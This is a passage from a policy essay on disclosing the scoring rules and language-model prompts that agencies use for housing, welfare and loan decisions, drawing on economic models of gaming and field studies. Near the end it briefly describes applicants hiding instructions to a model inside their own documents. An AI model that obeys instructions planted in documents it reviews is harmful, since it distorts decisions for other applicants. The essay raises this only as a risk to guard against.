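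Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will act, either. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government divided people's annual income evenly across the year to decide whether they had been overpaid. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 a fortnight while claiming. The mistake is easy to show with an invented example like this, and critics pointed it out publicly from early in the scheme, but the government kept averaging for years. Pénicaud told the French deputies that the Netherlands has registered 1,384 systems and recently had another scandal over a predictive one.

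### Prompts that staff type themselves

None of these schemes captures the questions officials ask chatbots day to day, but freedom of information requests sometimes can. In March 2025 the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported in New Scientist that he had obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "quantum" meant. The department at first refused to release his whole history because it mixed official and private use, but agreed when the magazine limited the request to what he had asked in his official capacity.

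This useful but modest precedent shows that a prompt can be an official record like an email, at least when a minister writes it for work. Kyle's questions were harmless and weren't used to decide anyone's case. The law also covers only information that an authority still holds, so an official who deletes a conversation may leave nothing to release. A British central department can refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of staff time to answer, and a council can refuse one that would take more than 18. Searching thousands of case files for typed prompts could easily exceed either limit.

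Publishing caseworkers' prompts would also expose personal details about the people they concern. Ms Varga should be able to see what an officer typed about her, but her neighbours shouldn't. The office could give staff standard prompts with a blank for the case details, publish the blank versions, and store each completed prompt in the person's file. If officers keep adding the same sentence by hand, the office should publish that sentence too.

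### What applicants do with a published score

Agencies that resist publication often argue that people will game the rules. Economists have a simple model of this. Suppose each unit of some feature raises an applicant's chance of approval by *w*, approval is worth *v* to her, and shifting the feature by *m* units costs her c·m²/2, so that each further unit costs more than the last. Her net gain is

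v·w·m − c·m²/2

The gain is largest where one more unit costs exactly as much as it brings in, which is where v·w = c·m. She therefore shifts the feature by

m = v·w / c

Suppose a lender announces that each payment into an applicant's bank account over the past three months adds 2 percentage points to her chance of getting a loan. The loan is worth $1,000 to her. She can create payments by having relatives send her money that she later returns, and *c* is $5. She will arrange 1,000 × 0.02 / 5 = 4 payments. They raise her chance by 8 points, which is worth $80 to her, and cost her the equivalent of $40 in effort.

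If the lender doubles the weight to 4 points, she arranges 8 payments and her chance rises by 32 points. The distortion is w·m = v·w²/c, so it quadruples when the weight doubles. A score that depends heavily on one feature is therefore much more tempting to game than one that spreads its weight over several.

Gaming does little harm to the lender's accuracy if everyone does it equally. If every applicant adds four payments, the lender can subtract four from everyone and rank them as before, though each has wasted $40. Accuracy suffers when gaming costs some applicants more than others. An applicant with a large family might have a *c* of 5 and gain 8 points, while one with few relatives has a *c* of 20, arranges one payment and gains 2. If the second applicant was the safer borrower by 3 points, the lender now ranks her below the first.

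The model leaves out honesty, mistakes and the fear of getting caught, all of which reduce gaming. A fine for false statements works like a higher *c*.

With language models, *c* can fall close to zero, because an applicant who has read the prompt can have a chatbot rewrite her statement in the prompt's vocabulary in a minute. Knowing which model the institution uses may also help her, since the hiring models that Xu and colleagues tested favoured summaries they had written themselves. An institution whose recommendations depend on phrasing therefore has a good reason to keep its prompt secret, but it would do better to remove that dependence. If the housing office makes its software cite a dated record for each finding, an applicant gains very little by rewording her account of hardship.

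### Gaming and real improvement

People can also respond to a published rule by doing what the institution wants. The loan applicant could increase the payments into her account by working extra shifts, and the lender would be right to approve her. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan ask when a scoring rule can encourage real effort rather than just better-looking numbers. Their running example is a student who can study or cheat.

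Their idea also applies to an unemployment office that scores claimants on how hard they look for work. Suppose an hour of careful searching produces 2 applications and, on average, half an interview, while an hour of sending the same email to every firm produces 10 applications and no interviews. If the office gives a point for each application and nothing for interviews, careful searching earns 2 points an hour and mass mailing earns 10, so the rule rewards mass mailing. If the office also gives *b* points for each interview, careful searching earns 2 + 0.5*b* points an hour, which exceeds 10 when *b* is above 16. At 20 points per interview, careful searching earns 12 points an hour, so the office can publish the rule and let people pursue points.

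No choice of weights will work if faking beats real effort on every measure, as when a friend with a company can provide sham papers for 3 applications and one interview in an hour. The office then has to measure something else, for instance by confirming interviews with employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider rules under which a better result on a measure never lowers the score. They prove that if any such rule can motivate real effort, a simple weighted sum can too, so an office doesn't need a complicated formula to discourage faking.

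Secrecy would defeat the purpose here. A claimant who doesn't know that interviews count has no reason to try for them.

### Evidence from Kenya and Colombia

Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested the gaming model with real people in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Lenders in Kenya decide on small loans based on how applicants use their phones. The researchers built an app that imitated this process, gave it to more than 1,500 people, and paid them according to what it inferred about them from their calls and texts. Only some participants saw the formula.

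Before that, the researchers had offered people money to change particular habits, which let them estimate *c* for each one. Outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. The researchers then built an adjusted formula that put less weight on habits that were easy to change. When participants knew the rules, this formula predicted better than the ordinary one. The researchers estimated that disclosure reduced the ordinary formula's predictive performance by roughly 23 percent, while a public adjusted formula performed only about 8 percent worse than a secret one.

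The loss was real in both cases, so agencies have reason to worry about gaming. But the experiment suggests that most of the loss comes from publishing a formula that wasn't designed for publication. Phone habits are unusually easy to change, and the stakes in the experiment were small. A family's application for a flat involves much larger stakes and may depend on facts that are harder to change.

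Gaming occurred in a Colombian welfare programme that scored households on their living conditions and offered benefits to those below a cut-off. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) report in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* that a sharp cluster of households appeared just under the cut-off at about the time local officials received the scoring formula. The cluster was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

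This evidence supports arguments both for and against publication. The formula was gamed once people had it, as the sceptics would predict, but only officials had it. Residents who might have noticed that a mayor's supporters were all scoring one point under the limit were less able to check.

### When deliberate vagueness works

Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer give the most careful argument for not telling people exactly how they will be judged in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for him, but his employer doesn't. Suppose a caseworker should process claims both quickly and accurately. If he knows how much each counts towards his bonus, he puts his effort into whichever comes more easily to him. But he hedges by working on both if he knows only that one will count more, without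 knowing which.

The drawback for the employer is that this exposes the worker to risk, since the worker can do a reasonable job and still earn little if the wrong task counts. The economists find that vagueness can still work better than the best transparent scheme, especially when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker only slightly prefers one to the other. Teachers use the same principle when they announce a syllabus but not the exam questions.

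An agency can't use this to defend hidden criteria. The worker in the model knows what both tasks are and that their weights are uncertain, and lacks only the weights themselves. A comparable housing office would publish everything it considers and withhold only some of the numbers. It would disclose much more than Ms Varga's office does. The model also concerns how a worker divides his effort, but a housing office has no reason to want a homeless family to divide its effort evenly between several kinds of hardship, and a family sleeping in a car can't easily bear extra risk.

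### Who gains from secrecy

A secret rule rarely stays secret from everyone. Former employees know it, consultants work it out from hundreds of cases, and applicants compare notes with friends. If two loan applicants both have a *c* of 5 and the lender publishes its rule, each gains 8 points and their order stays the same. If the lender keeps the rule secret but one applicant learns it from a cousin who works there, only she gains the 8 points.

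*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Yahav Bechavod, Chara Podimata and co-authors, 2022) models people who can't see the decision rule and infer it from the results of others in their own circle. Groups with different experience therefore form different ideas of what counts and work on different things. Some groups improve much less than others, and in some cases a group's real quality declines because its members have concentrated on the wrong features. The paper is mainly theoretical, so it shows that secrecy can produce this inequality but doesn't measure its size in any actual office.

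Another reply to the worry about gaming is that an institution can safely publish criteria that are hard to fake, such as earnings that an employer has reported to the tax authority or a hospital's record of a stay. If *c* is $500 in the lending example, an applicant shifts the feature by only 0.04 units, and publication does almost no damage.

However, some facts that are hard to fake are also hard for an honest person to prove. Ms Varga's nights in the car left no official record. If the office accepts only nights recorded by a shelter or the police, it will stop people from inventing nights outdoors, but it will also refuse her. The best criteria are hard to fake and easy to prove when true, but some kinds of need may have no such criteria. The office then has to choose between accepting some false claims and turning away some true ones. This is a housing policy decision, and the office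 should state publicly which it has chosen.

### What to publish, withhold and delay

Gaming is a reason to hold back particular numbers and indicators, not a whole record. The housing office could divide its material as follows.

| Material | Who sees it, and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria, definitions and cut-offs | Everyone, before applying | Applicants need them to prepare and to object |
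| Prompts | Everyone, minus any passage that lists fraud indicators | They may contain criteria |
| Lowest score that won a place | Everyone, after each round | The office doesn't know it earlier |
| Exact weights on facts that are easy to fake | Auditors now, everyone once the office replaces them | Early release invites gaming |
| Fraud indicators in use | Auditors only | Publication would help people evade them |
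| Test results | Everyone, as soon as they are ready | They may be the only sign of a learned rule |
| Real files used in tests | Auditors only | They describe private lives |

An auditor can do little for the public unless she has the right to publish her conclusions, many of which reveal nothing secret. If a filter stops 1,000 payments in a year and investigators confirm fraud in 100 cases, the office can announce that 900 people lost a payment for no good reason, and how long they waited to get it back, without revealing any indicators. Once the office retires an indicator, it can publish that too, along with how often the indicator was wrong.

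Security is another argument against publication, separate from gaming. At the French hearing, the deputy Philippe Latombe recalled that a court had upheld the government's refusal to publish the algorithm of Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, because publication might expose security flaws. Pénicaud answered that the British view is that an agency should repair such flaws rather than refuse to publish. She is right about ordinary weaknesses in code, which attackers may find anyway. Repair is less dependable with a language model, because an applicant who knows the prompt can hide instructions to the model in her own documents, and vendors have not found a complete defence. An office that worries about this can still publish its criteria and definitions in plain words and show the exact prompt only to auditors.

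Publishing the rules takes staff time. A Canadian department has to answer 106 questions at the start of a project and again before launch, consult its lawyers and privacy officials, and publish the result in two languages. A small housing office couldn't do that for every tool. The vendor could write the parts that are the same for all customers, and the office could copy the rest from records it needs for appeals anyway, such as the prompt and the model version. Testing takes more work, so the office should begin with the tools that can cause someone to lose a home or an income.

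Contracts with vendors can also prevent publication. Courts can weigh a vendor's trade secret claim against an applicant's rights, but an office avoids that dispute if it settles what it can publish before it buys. Under the Canadian guidance, departments should check whether trade secrets will limit their ability to examine and test a system. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, kept the government's right to test vendors' software and to bring in outside auditors, but proposed dropping the duty to release source code that the government owns. A housing office needs at least a clause that lets it publish the prompts its staff write and the results of its own tests. Some vendors may refuse, and the office should find that out before it moves its case files onto their software.
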